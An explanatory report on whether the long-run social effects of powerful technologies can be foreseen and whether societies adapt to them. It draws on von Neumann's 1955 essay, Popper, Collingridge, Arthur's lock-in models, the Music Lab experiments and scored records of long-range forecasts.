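# Can the long-run effects of powerful technologies be predicted, and do societies adapt to them?

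## What does it mean to predict, or adapt to, a powerful technology?

Some technologies increase people's power both to build and to destroy. Nuclear fission drives power stations and bombs, and the laboratory skills used to make a vaccine can also make a germ more dangerous. People who study such technologies disagree about how far anyone can foresee their effects on a society over decades and centuries. They also disagree about whether societies cope with them because somebody saw the danger early or because many people adjusted a little at a time. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) treats the growing power "to both improve and damage the world" as a recurring problem, and includes genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering among his examples.

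The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) answered both questions in about fifteen pages in *Can we survive technology?*. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* credits him, one of its first professors, with pioneering work on the modern computer, game theory (the mathematics of strategy) and nuclear deterrence, and in 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote the essay for the business magazine Fortune, which had asked eminent Americans to imagine their country in 1980 under the title "The Fabulous Future". Jordan Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, singles out von Neumann's essay as the exception in a generally cheerful collection.

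### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann argued that by 1955 the earth was becoming too small to absorb the tensions that new machines produced. The industrial revolution had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. He thought that human reaction times and habits fix the length of most undertakings, so firms, armies and states used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this growth worked as a safety factor, because there was always more territory, and a wider political union, to absorb the tensions. As evidence that this was ending, he noted that by 1940 the larger countries of continental Western Europe were already too small to survive a serious defeat, and only Russia could lose badly and fight on. He feared that with nuclear weapons, a minor invention could decide a war before the other side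 had time to devise a counter to it.

The techniques that create the danger are the useful ones, or close relatives of them, and the more useful they are, the more disruptive they can be. Von Neumann therefore ruled out prohibition. He argued that the sciences are so closely connected that blocking one branch for good would mean stopping them all. Governments that tried to separate military science from open science had managed it for perhaps five years at a time, and he doubted that a division of any field into useful and harmful subjects would last ten. A ban would have to hold everywhere, since a rival gains by breaking it, and an authority strong enough to enforce it worldwide could exist only if the nations had already settled their quarrels. He thought the most important reason was cultural: an industrial civilisation would not accept such a restraint unless the disasters it feared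 had already happened.

He thought abolishing war would be a better solution, but he did not count on it, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted no more than twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day to day or year to year.

Von Neumann was also modest about plans because even small technical changes had transformed political and social relationships in ways that were "not a priori predictable" from the inventions themselves. Most contemporaries who guessed at the effects had guessed wrong. His most hopeful answer to whether people could adjust quickly enough was that the species had met similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence, but declined to prescribe specific steps.

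Parts of this pull against each other. The hope rests on earlier tests, yet by his own account societies passed those tests with room to spare, and the room had gone. There is also a difficulty in the word "correct". Somebody has to know which small decisions are the correct ones, so the advice assumes that foresight works a year ahead even if it fails thirty years ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes, suspected that the smartest man in the world was admitting he did not know what to do. (Small steps had not always been von Neumann's taste. According to Antikythera's *Interlude No Perfect Heroes or Villains*, he advocated a pre-emptive nuclear strike in 1950, while the Soviet arsenal was still far behind the American one.)

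The writer of a forum post titled *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* reads him as thinking it hopeless to push protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and disagrees. The objection has some force, because a lead of a few years could be worth having even if nobody can separate the useful from the harmful forever. Von Neumann himself granted that a few years may matter in military secrecy.

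### What he expected by 1980, and what came

Von Neumann thought social consequences were unpredictable, but he made many technical predictions. He hedged most of them with "may" or "probably" and gave some no firmer date than "a few decades", so their accuracy can only be scored roughly.

Von Neumann was far too hopeful about energy. He wrote that it might be free in a few decades, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemists. Nuclear power did grow quickly, but customers still pay for the electricity. According to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), three American reactors supplied 0.1 per cent of the country's electricity in 1960, and 71 reactors supplied 11 per cent in 1980. The share was 20 per cent in 2017 and 18 per cent in 2025, the latter according to EIA figures cited by the law firm Spencer Fane in *Nuclear Power in the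 U.S*. He also expected the main trend to be transmutation, the industrial conversion of one chemical element into another. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blogger's line-by-line commentary on the essay, describes that prospect as still in the distant future.

His predictions about automation were much better. Computers with thousands of vacuum tubes were then doing scientific calculation and large-scale accounting, and he was sure they would also be used for industrial control, logistics and economic planning. Fabius Maximus accepts this as a good summary of the following decades, and it is hard to dispute.

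The boldest forecast was about the weather. Von Neumann believed that science was rapidly approaching the ability to predict the effects of large interventions in the atmosphere, and that deliberate control of climate would probably come within decades, for an investment on the scale of the railways. What exists today is mostly cloud seeding, the practice of scattering particles into clouds to bring down rain or snow, which was already under way when he wrote. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the benefits as unproven after eighty years, with estimates of extra precipitation ranging from 0 to 20 per cent. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) found that state and local agencies in nine states spent, or planned to spend, at least $20 million on cloud seeding in 2024, far less than the investment von Neumann had in mind. Solar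 geoengineering, the attempt to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is still an emerging field, but interest in it is rising. More than half of the nearly 600 outdoor trials proposed since 1971 date from 2019 to 2023. Von Neumann's forecast may therefore still come true, though later than he expected.

Meanwhile people changed the climate without meaning to. Von Neumann had also suggested in passing that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

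He made few firm predictions about politics. He thought the crisis would probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, but that it would be presumptuous to say whether war would come. No nuclear war came, and nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than people in the 1950s had expected. His essay shows that a forecaster can be right about one aspect of a technology and badly wrong about another, though half a dozen forecasts are too few to establish how good long-range forecasting is. The word "predict" therefore needs a more careful definition, as do a few other terms.

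### Some definitions

A dual-use technology is one whose beneficial and destructive uses depend on the same knowledge or equipment. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in lorry bombs.

Institutions are the rules and organisations of a society that outlast individual people, such as states, churches, markets, courts and treaties. The long run here means several decades or more after a technology spreads, which is about how long institutions take to change much.

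Adaptation means changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from a technology without changing what it can do or how widely it has spread. Pedestrian crossings, for example, reduce deaths while leaving cars as fast and as common as before. Capability control means limiting what the technology can do or who can get it, as when a haulage firm fits its lorries with speed limiters. Von Neumann's argument against prohibition is an argument against capability control, at least as a lasting solution.

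Muddling through means making policy by small steps and corrections, without a full plan or forecast. A town council muddles through when it puts a stop sign at a dangerous corner, waits to see whether the crashes end, and tries a traffic light if they don't. The political scientist Charles Lindblom developed this approach into a theory of how governments do and should work. Muddling through is a way of arriving at changes, whereas adaptation is a change that reduces harm, however people arrive at it. A government can plan an adaptation decades ahead, as when it builds sea walls based on a long-range forecast. It can also arrive at capability control by muddling through, adding one export restriction at a time.

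### Four things one might predict

A prediction about a technology may be about what it will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, how people will use it, or how it will affect institutions.

A technology's capabilities are the easiest of these to predict, because physical law limits them and engineers can test them. Even so, specialists can be wrong about a single event involving a device they built themselves. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, along with fallout they had not expected.

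Predicting when a technology will arrive is harder than predicting whether it is possible, because the date also depends on how much money and effort people put in and on how many unsolved problems remain, which nobody can count in advance. Von Neumann's remarks on climate control contain no obvious error in physics, but his forecast failed because he underestimated how long it would take to understand the atmosphere.

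Predicting how a technology will be used also requires predicting people's choices, which depend on what they will pay for, what their rivals are doing, what the law allows and which other inventions appear at the same time. Computing is a good example, because von Neumann knew the technical trend better than almost anyone. In a short piece on atomic defence, reprinted in his *Collected Works*, he estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold gain in a decade. His 1955 essay describes computers being used in factories and planning offices, but it doesn't mention computers in the home or strangers talking to one another through them.

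Effects on institutions are the furthest removed from the technology itself. They depend on how people use it, and then on how governments, firms and churches respond to that use, to each other's responses, and sometimes to the forecasts themselves. In the case of weather control, von Neumann expected a powerful technique to arrive, nations to exploit it, and "new political forms" to become necessary. The American military did secretly seed clouds in Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon, but this did not win the war, as Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* recounts. States then wrote a treaty forbidding hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, records that the United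 States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1975 and that the convention entered into force in October 1978. Developed weather weapons did not exist when governments signed it, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Agreement on Military Use of the Weather Is Signed*, so the new political form came before 1980 and before the technology it was meant to govern.

The difficulty accumulates because each further prediction adds another chance of error. Suppose a forecaster has an 80 per cent chance of being right about what a technology can do and, if she has been right so far, the same chance of being right about each of the next three matters, which are when this will happen, how the technology will be used and how it will affect institutions. Her chance of being right about everything falls from 80 per cent after the first prediction to about 41 per cent after the fourth. These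 figures are invented, and 80 per cent is generous for anything several decades away.

The arithmetic applies only to forecasts that work out a technology's social effects from the technology itself. Forecasts can also start elsewhere, such as from how institutions behave, and a broad forecast of this kind can be right even when its assumptions about the technology are wrong. Von Neumann was wrong about the pace of climate control but right that states would want rules for it, presumably because he understood how states behave. Such forecasts are usually too vague, though, to guide decisions about what to build or forbid.

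### Three claims

The view that von Neumann sketched, and that others have since held with more confidence, combines three claims:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-run outcomes of powerful technologies.
2. Societies usually adapt to them.
3. People should therefore go ahead, and correct their course as they go.

People often claim both that a technology's long-run effects can't be predicted and that societies will adapt to them, but either claim can be true without the other. Societies might fail to adapt to effects that nobody could have foreseen. They might also adapt to predictable effects, as when towns built crossings because fast cars were, as expected, killing pedestrians.

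The policy conclusion, that societies should proceed by small corrections, is the most open to objection. Even if nobody can foresee the long run and societies usually adapt, a single exception could leave nobody to make the corrections. And a person who cannot tell where a technology leads cannot be sure that delay would lead somewhere worse. On the other hand, small corrections might be the right approach even if long-range forecasts were excellent, if no one had the power to act on them. This is close to von Neumann's own position. He recommended day-to-day judgment because he thought every other safeguard would fail, and he did not promise that it would succeed. The economist Tyler Cowen, who defends going ahead today, argues more directly from the unpredictability of the long run.

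The rest of this report examines these claims in turn. It first considers whether anyone can foresee long-run effects, both in principle and on the record of scored forecasts and the histories of printing and nuclear weapons. It then considers whether societies adapt, including how they do it, how quickly, and what happens when attack develops faster than defence. We need to answer both questions before we can judge whether going ahead with a technology and correcting problems as they appear is good advice.

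## Are there reasons in principle why long-run effects cannot be foreseen?

Several philosophers and social scientists have argued that an obstacle to predicting the long-run effects of technology would remain even if forecasters had all the data they wanted. If forecasters lacked only data and effort, long-range forecasts of technology might improve as weather forecasts did in the twentieth century, through more measurements and faster computers. The best-known argument that the obstacle is one of principle is Karl Popper's.

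### Popper on future knowledge

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against people who claimed to have discovered laws of history, especially Marxists. He called the search for such laws "historicism". He first published the text as journal articles in 1944 and 1945, and later admitted that they had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He gave the refutation in the preface to the 1957 book.

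Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that there can be no science of history that predicts revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses.

Hardly anyone denies that knowledge influences history. Popper pointed out that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to grant it. The argument therefore depends on the claim about future knowledge. A person who could set out the physics of the next century in detail would already possess it, so it would be the physics of this century. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book in *Historical Laws*, found the argument inconclusive because historical conditions in turn shape the growth of knowledge. They do, and someone who understands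 those conditions may be able to guess what scientists will work on. Governments at war, for example, pay for research on weapons. But that person would still be far from knowing what the scientists will find.

A more serious weakness is that Popper's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Knowledge can strongly influence history without deciding every part of it, and his premises rule out predicting only the parts that depend on new discoveries. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades, because good wheat land and the natural nitrate deposits that could raise yields were both running out. He said the remedy was for chemists to learn to take nitrogen from the air, and in 1909 Fritz Haber found a practical way to do this. Crookes could not have described Haber's process, and he could not be sure that anyone would find one.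 His forecast was still useful because it told people what would happen with or without the discovery. It would have been much harder in 1898 to foresee that the process would arrive just in time to keep Germany supplied with explosives through the First World War.

Popper accepted conditional forecasts but objected to prophecy, by which he meant unconditional statements about the future course of history. An article on Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx was not a prophet in this sense, since he pointed to tendencies and did not call them inevitable.

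Popper's argument also doesn't rule out statistical forecasts. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and a historian might estimate how often new weapons start arms races without knowing what the next weapon will be. These estimates assume that the future will resemble the past. New discoveries can make that assumption false, so the estimates become less reliable over longer periods. Popper's argument doesn't show how much less reliable they become, so that has to be estimated from the record of scored forecasts.

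### Collingridge on acting too early or too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that if people cannot foresee a technology's effects and wait to observe them, they may be unable to do much about them by the time they have seen enough. While a technology is young and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

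The effects of a young technology are hard to foresee, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, because the technology is still changing and its effects show only after people have built it into products, used it on a large scale and fitted it into economic life. Established technologies are hard to change because so much has grown up around them. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a society that wants to change one established technology has to change many others along with it.

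Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design or how they used it, but nobody could accurately predict the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, the harms were obvious, but whole cities depended on cars. The lead also illustrates Popper's argument. Engineers at General Motors discovered only in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, so even the most thorough study of cars in 1908 could not have revealed that hazard.

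Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake did little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for special infrastructure, and found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. An electricity company that plans twenty small power stations can stop after eight if demand falls short, whereas one that has half built a single enormous station has spent heavily and has no electricity to sell.

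Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out what monitoring air pollution would cost. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it may also be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach. He adds that for most technologies, people are neither completely ignorant of the consequences nor certain to learn of them too late. The electric car was a new technology of sorts in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Croy advises making sure that some of the options under development are correctable, without insisting that all of them are.

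He is right that Collingridge needs some forecasts. But checking for Collingridge's warning signs takes very little forecasting, because anyone can read the lead time and unit size from the plans. A person can therefore know that a mistake would be hard to undo without knowing what the mistake will be.

### Arthur and the urn

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued that a technology may become entrenched through luck, which would make entrenchment matter more than if only the best technologies became entrenched. In his model, from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), people choose between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. Railway gauges are a real example because, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

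In a simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, half of all buyers prefer technology A by ten points, the other half prefer B by ten points, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer. But once A is more than ten adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and every later buyer chooses A. B is equally likely to gain such a lead first. One of the two is certain to take over the market eventually, but a forecaster who knows exactly what buyers want and what each technology offers still can't predict which, because that depends on the order in which buyers arrive.

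The technology that wins may be the worse one in the long run, even though every buyer chose sensibly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift the outcome. Expectations can strengthen the effect, since a buyer who thinks a technology will win has one more reason to buy it.

A standard example from probability theory illustrates the difference between accidents that last and accidents that fade. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of drawing two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four.

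The same holds for any number of draws. After *n* draws, any particular sequence with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely. If the drawing goes on forever, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

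This urn illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because the final share of red balls becomes easier to predict as the draws go on but harder to change. Before the first draw, nobody has any reason to expect one final share over another. If the first ball is red, red will end up in the majority three times out of four. After a hundred draws, an observer can be fairly confident that the final share will be within about ten percentage points of the current one. But someone who wants equal numbers needs to add only one blue ball when the urn holds two red and one blue, and 200 when it holds 600 red and 400 blue.

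Now suppose that each drawn ball goes back with an extra ball of the other colour. A run of red draws adds blue balls, which makes blue draws more likely, and each blue draw adds a red ball. The share of red therefore returns to one half whatever happens at the start. After a hundred draws, it will be between about 44 and 56 per cent in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions. Each draw is still random, but anybody can forecast the approximate share before the drawing begins, because deviations correct themselves.

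If smog reliably leads to clean-air laws and crashes to safer roads, a forecaster can predict that harm will stay within limits, even without knowing what the next machine will be. Someone who is confident that societies will adapt is therefore making a long-range forecast, and can't consistently hold that all such forecasts are worthless. In practice, technologies are subject to self-reinforcing and self-correcting processes at the same time. Firms move to a city because other firms are there, then rising rents drive some of them away. Only historical studies can show how often early advantages last.

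### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different accident would have changed the result. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running the same small music market eight times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, and invited them to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", in which people could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

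The researchers ran two experiments this way, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the songs in each world were listed by number of downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of the people who saw no download counts.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this as the average gap in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. The gap was larger than the one between random halves of the independent group, and larger still when the website ranked the songs. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds had the same songs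 and indistinguishable audiences, so more research into the songs or the audiences could not have removed the uncertainty.

Half of the participants listened to no more than one song, and the researchers acknowledge that their market was unlike a real one. They expected social influence to be much stronger outside the experiment, which would make success even less predictable. A more important difference for powerful technologies is that nobody suffered for downloading a mediocre song, while a government that picks a mediocre rifle may lose a war.

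### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts misled participants by inverting the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The inversion did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

People act on published forecasts, so a forecast can have the same effect as a false download count. Genus and Stirling summarise an example from energy planning that Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners worry more about shortages than surpluses, so they forecast demand generously and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. This appears to prove the planners right, although a lower forecast and some spending on efficiency might have worked just as well.

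A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Crookes wanted chemists to avert the wheat shortage he predicted, and if his warning sped up their work, it made the shortage less likely.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose that a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that she gains a fifth of a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50. If a pollster announces 55 per cent, she will get 56, but if the pollster announces 56.25 per cent, she will get exactly that. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as voters' response to the forecast has no sudden jumps. But the pollster has to know how people respond in order to find it, and nobody knows how people will respond to a technology's effects fifty years from now,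 when most of them will be too young to have read the forecast.

### Dafoe's case for determinism

These arguments give a lot of weight to particular people, such as the chemist who makes a discovery or the customers who happen to arrive early. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that their choices may make little difference over long periods and large areas. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, and he tried to work out when the view might be correct. Much depends on scale. A historian who studies a single laboratory may be right that its arguments could have gone the other way, even if societies almost everywhere adopted the same techniques over several centuries.

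Dafoe's proposed mechanism is military and economic competition. A state that refuses a better weapon risks defeat by rivals that adopt it, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process risks being bankrupted by competitors that use it. Over time, most of the survivors are those that adopted the technique, even if they didn't want it and nobody planned or foresaw the outcome.

Japan's rulers faced no serious military rival after the civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, and they let their firearms stagnate. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 Japan had railways, arms factories and a modern navy that had defeated Russia's. Competition eventually forced Japan to modernize, but only after more than two centuries, which is further ahead than almost anyone would want to forecast.

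Some systematic evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism. States rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders adopt it faster when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. Researchers using Seshat, a databank on past societies, examined military technology in pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years. World population, contact between regions and advances such as iron-working and horse riding strongly predicted how it changed, while the size and government of individual states played no major part. This fits Dafoe's view that local choices have little effect in the long run, although contact between regions would also spread weapons if people simply copied what they admired.

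Competition can select only from existing techniques, so it does not help forecasters predict the discoveries Popper had in mind. It also has little effect when several arrangements work equally well, such as two railway gauges of similar width. Nor does it guarantee a good result. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because rivals work on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. If so, competition makes outcomes harder to avoid as well as easier to predict.

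### What could someone have foreseen about the motor car?

The early motor car is a good test of how widely each argument applies. In 1900 a well-informed observer could have forecast that armies and haulage firms would adopt motor vehicles once these outperformed horses, because any that refused would fall behind. She could also have forecast that cars would be hard to give up once jobs and houses depended on them, as had already happened with the railways, and that cars would kill pedestrians and governments would regulate them, as they had regulated earlier dangerous machines. None of these forecasts required knowledge of future discoveries, and accidents of timing could have delayed the outcomes but not prevented them.

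She could not have foreseen that lead would be added to petrol. She would also have had trouble predicting which engine would win, because in 1900 American factories built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones. Petrol engines may have won because they were better. But if early sales mattered as much as they do in Arthur's model, she could have understood all three engines perfectly and still have chosen the wrong one.

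Forecasts based on competition are better for broad features than for details, but the details sometimes matter most. The lead added to petrol was one such detail, and it harmed children on several continents. Competition is also a poor guide when the outcome depends on a few people and a single occasion, because it works by eliminating losers over many trials. After 1945 an observer could have expected the great powers to build atomic bombs for fear of one another, but could not have inferred from that fear whether any of them would use one in a crisis.

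## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

The obvious way to measure how quickly forecasts become less reliable over longer periods is to check old ones. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

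Many of the forecasts he looked at are too vague to be right or wrong. One from 1964 was that there would be "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or wider use of ordinary ones. Another from the same year was that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often a forecast has to be right to be reliable. Other forecasts were precise. One from 1972 was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Another, from 1980, was that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when it had about 6.1 billion. Both were fairly close, but they concerned quantities that change slowly and that people were already measuring.

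Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time did well if she had given each a 50 per cent chance, but was overconfident if she had given each 90 per cent. Without a baseline, we also can't tell whether the predictions were difficult. A forecaster can build an excellent record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser recommends comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same date or with a simple extrapolation of the trend, but neither comparison is possible for most old forecasts.

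Few of the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever checked whether the forecasts were right.

Scoring also leaves out developments that nobody predicted, so a forecaster loses no marks for missing even the most important invention. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about old technology forecasts, considers the failure to foresee home computers, the web and antibiotics worse than any prediction that fell short.

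### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of long-range forecasts that has been scored for accuracy comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a well-known nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that turned to long-range forecasting in the 1960s. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century.

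Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list of a hundred forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2017), the experts worked independently and rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard.

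The four best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, cheap high-capacity communications and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The panel gave its worst ratings to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, effective defence against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident in their list of a hundred innovations, fewer than half of which came true on time. They wrote that they would agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser inferred a minimum probability from the list that follows. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If the hundred were likelier than that, Kahn and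 Wiener must have given each of them a probability above 83 per cent.

An innovation that the panel thought possible but that had not yet happened got a 3 and counted as a failure. Some of the failed forecasts were therefore wrong about when a technology would arrive but may have been right that it could be built.

Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends. In 1967, the components of computers and communication systems were clearly getting better and cheaper every year, and they continued to do so.

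When a trend is fast and steady, even a large misjudgment shifts a forecast by only a few years. Suppose that the cost of computing halves every two years, and that a forecaster misjudges by a factor of eight how cheap it must become before most businesses will buy computers. Eight is three halvings, so her date is wrong by six years. If the cost falls by only 2 per cent a year, the same misjudgment makes her date wrong by about a century. Nobody in 1967 had a trend to extrapolate for human hibernation, so there was no particular reason to expect it in 1995 rather than 2095.

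### Trends that stopped

Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is easier to follow in hindsight. *What we got wrong*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies, cites a 1983 article on the future of marriage. Its author calculated that if American wives aged 25 to 44 kept entering the labour force as fast as they had between 1960 and 1980, within fifteen years 97.1 per cent of them would have or be seeking jobs, the same share as married men. The rise slowed and then stalled far below that level.

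Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes a technical blog, graded the predictions of eight people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The highest accuracy he gave was 10 per cent, for Patrick Dixon. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, based on the part of one book that Luu read, and found Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), too vague to score. Luu repeatedly found futurists assuming that a current trend would continue. Dixon, for example, noticed in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have a great many of them by 2005. Toffler, according to Luu, often identified a trend as important just before it stopped.

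Luu's most striking result concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts accelerating progress in almost every field. A widely repeated claim puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as only a year or two out. Luu graded the list that an article cited in support of this claim and got 7 per cent. Such a large gap over a single list mostly reflects disagreement about what counts as correct, and it is a reason to distrust any percentage from a single grader, including Luu. People who grade their own predictions tend to score well. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 per cent accurate, and that rereading Albright's paper was sobering.

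Luu also looked at people whose predictions had turned out better, including the early leaders of Microsoft and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got half of his right. Luu concluded that they knew their subject in depth and learned from their errors, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Around 2000, for example, chip engineers widely expected the fastest improvements to end soon, while Kurzweil was drawing curves on which they sped up. But Luu picked the successful predictors from memory, as he admits, and people tend to remember experts who were right. One of those he picked, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100 per cent mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions, so his score, too, is hard to interpret without a measure of how difficult the predictions were.

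### The Brier score

The remedy is to have forecasters state probabilities in advance and to score them by a fixed rule. The most common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it occurs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Her overall score is the average over all her forecasts. A perfect record scores 0, the worst possible record scores 1, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

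The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *p*, so she can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or hedging. The second term remains however well she forecasts. It is also the score of a person who knows how often such events happen and gives every case that probability. If the events happen 12 per cent of the time, this score is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. A score of 0.11 would be excellent for coin tosses but shows no skill on questions where change is that rare, so a Brier score is only informative when compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

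### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts had trouble beating simple rules when forecasting up to about five years ahead. He once wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But he had also asked a few of his forecasters some questions about the more distant future, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

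Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for forty possible border changes, such as secessions or transfers of territory between neighbours. The researchers counted forecasters as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic. The others were well-educated people from related fields.

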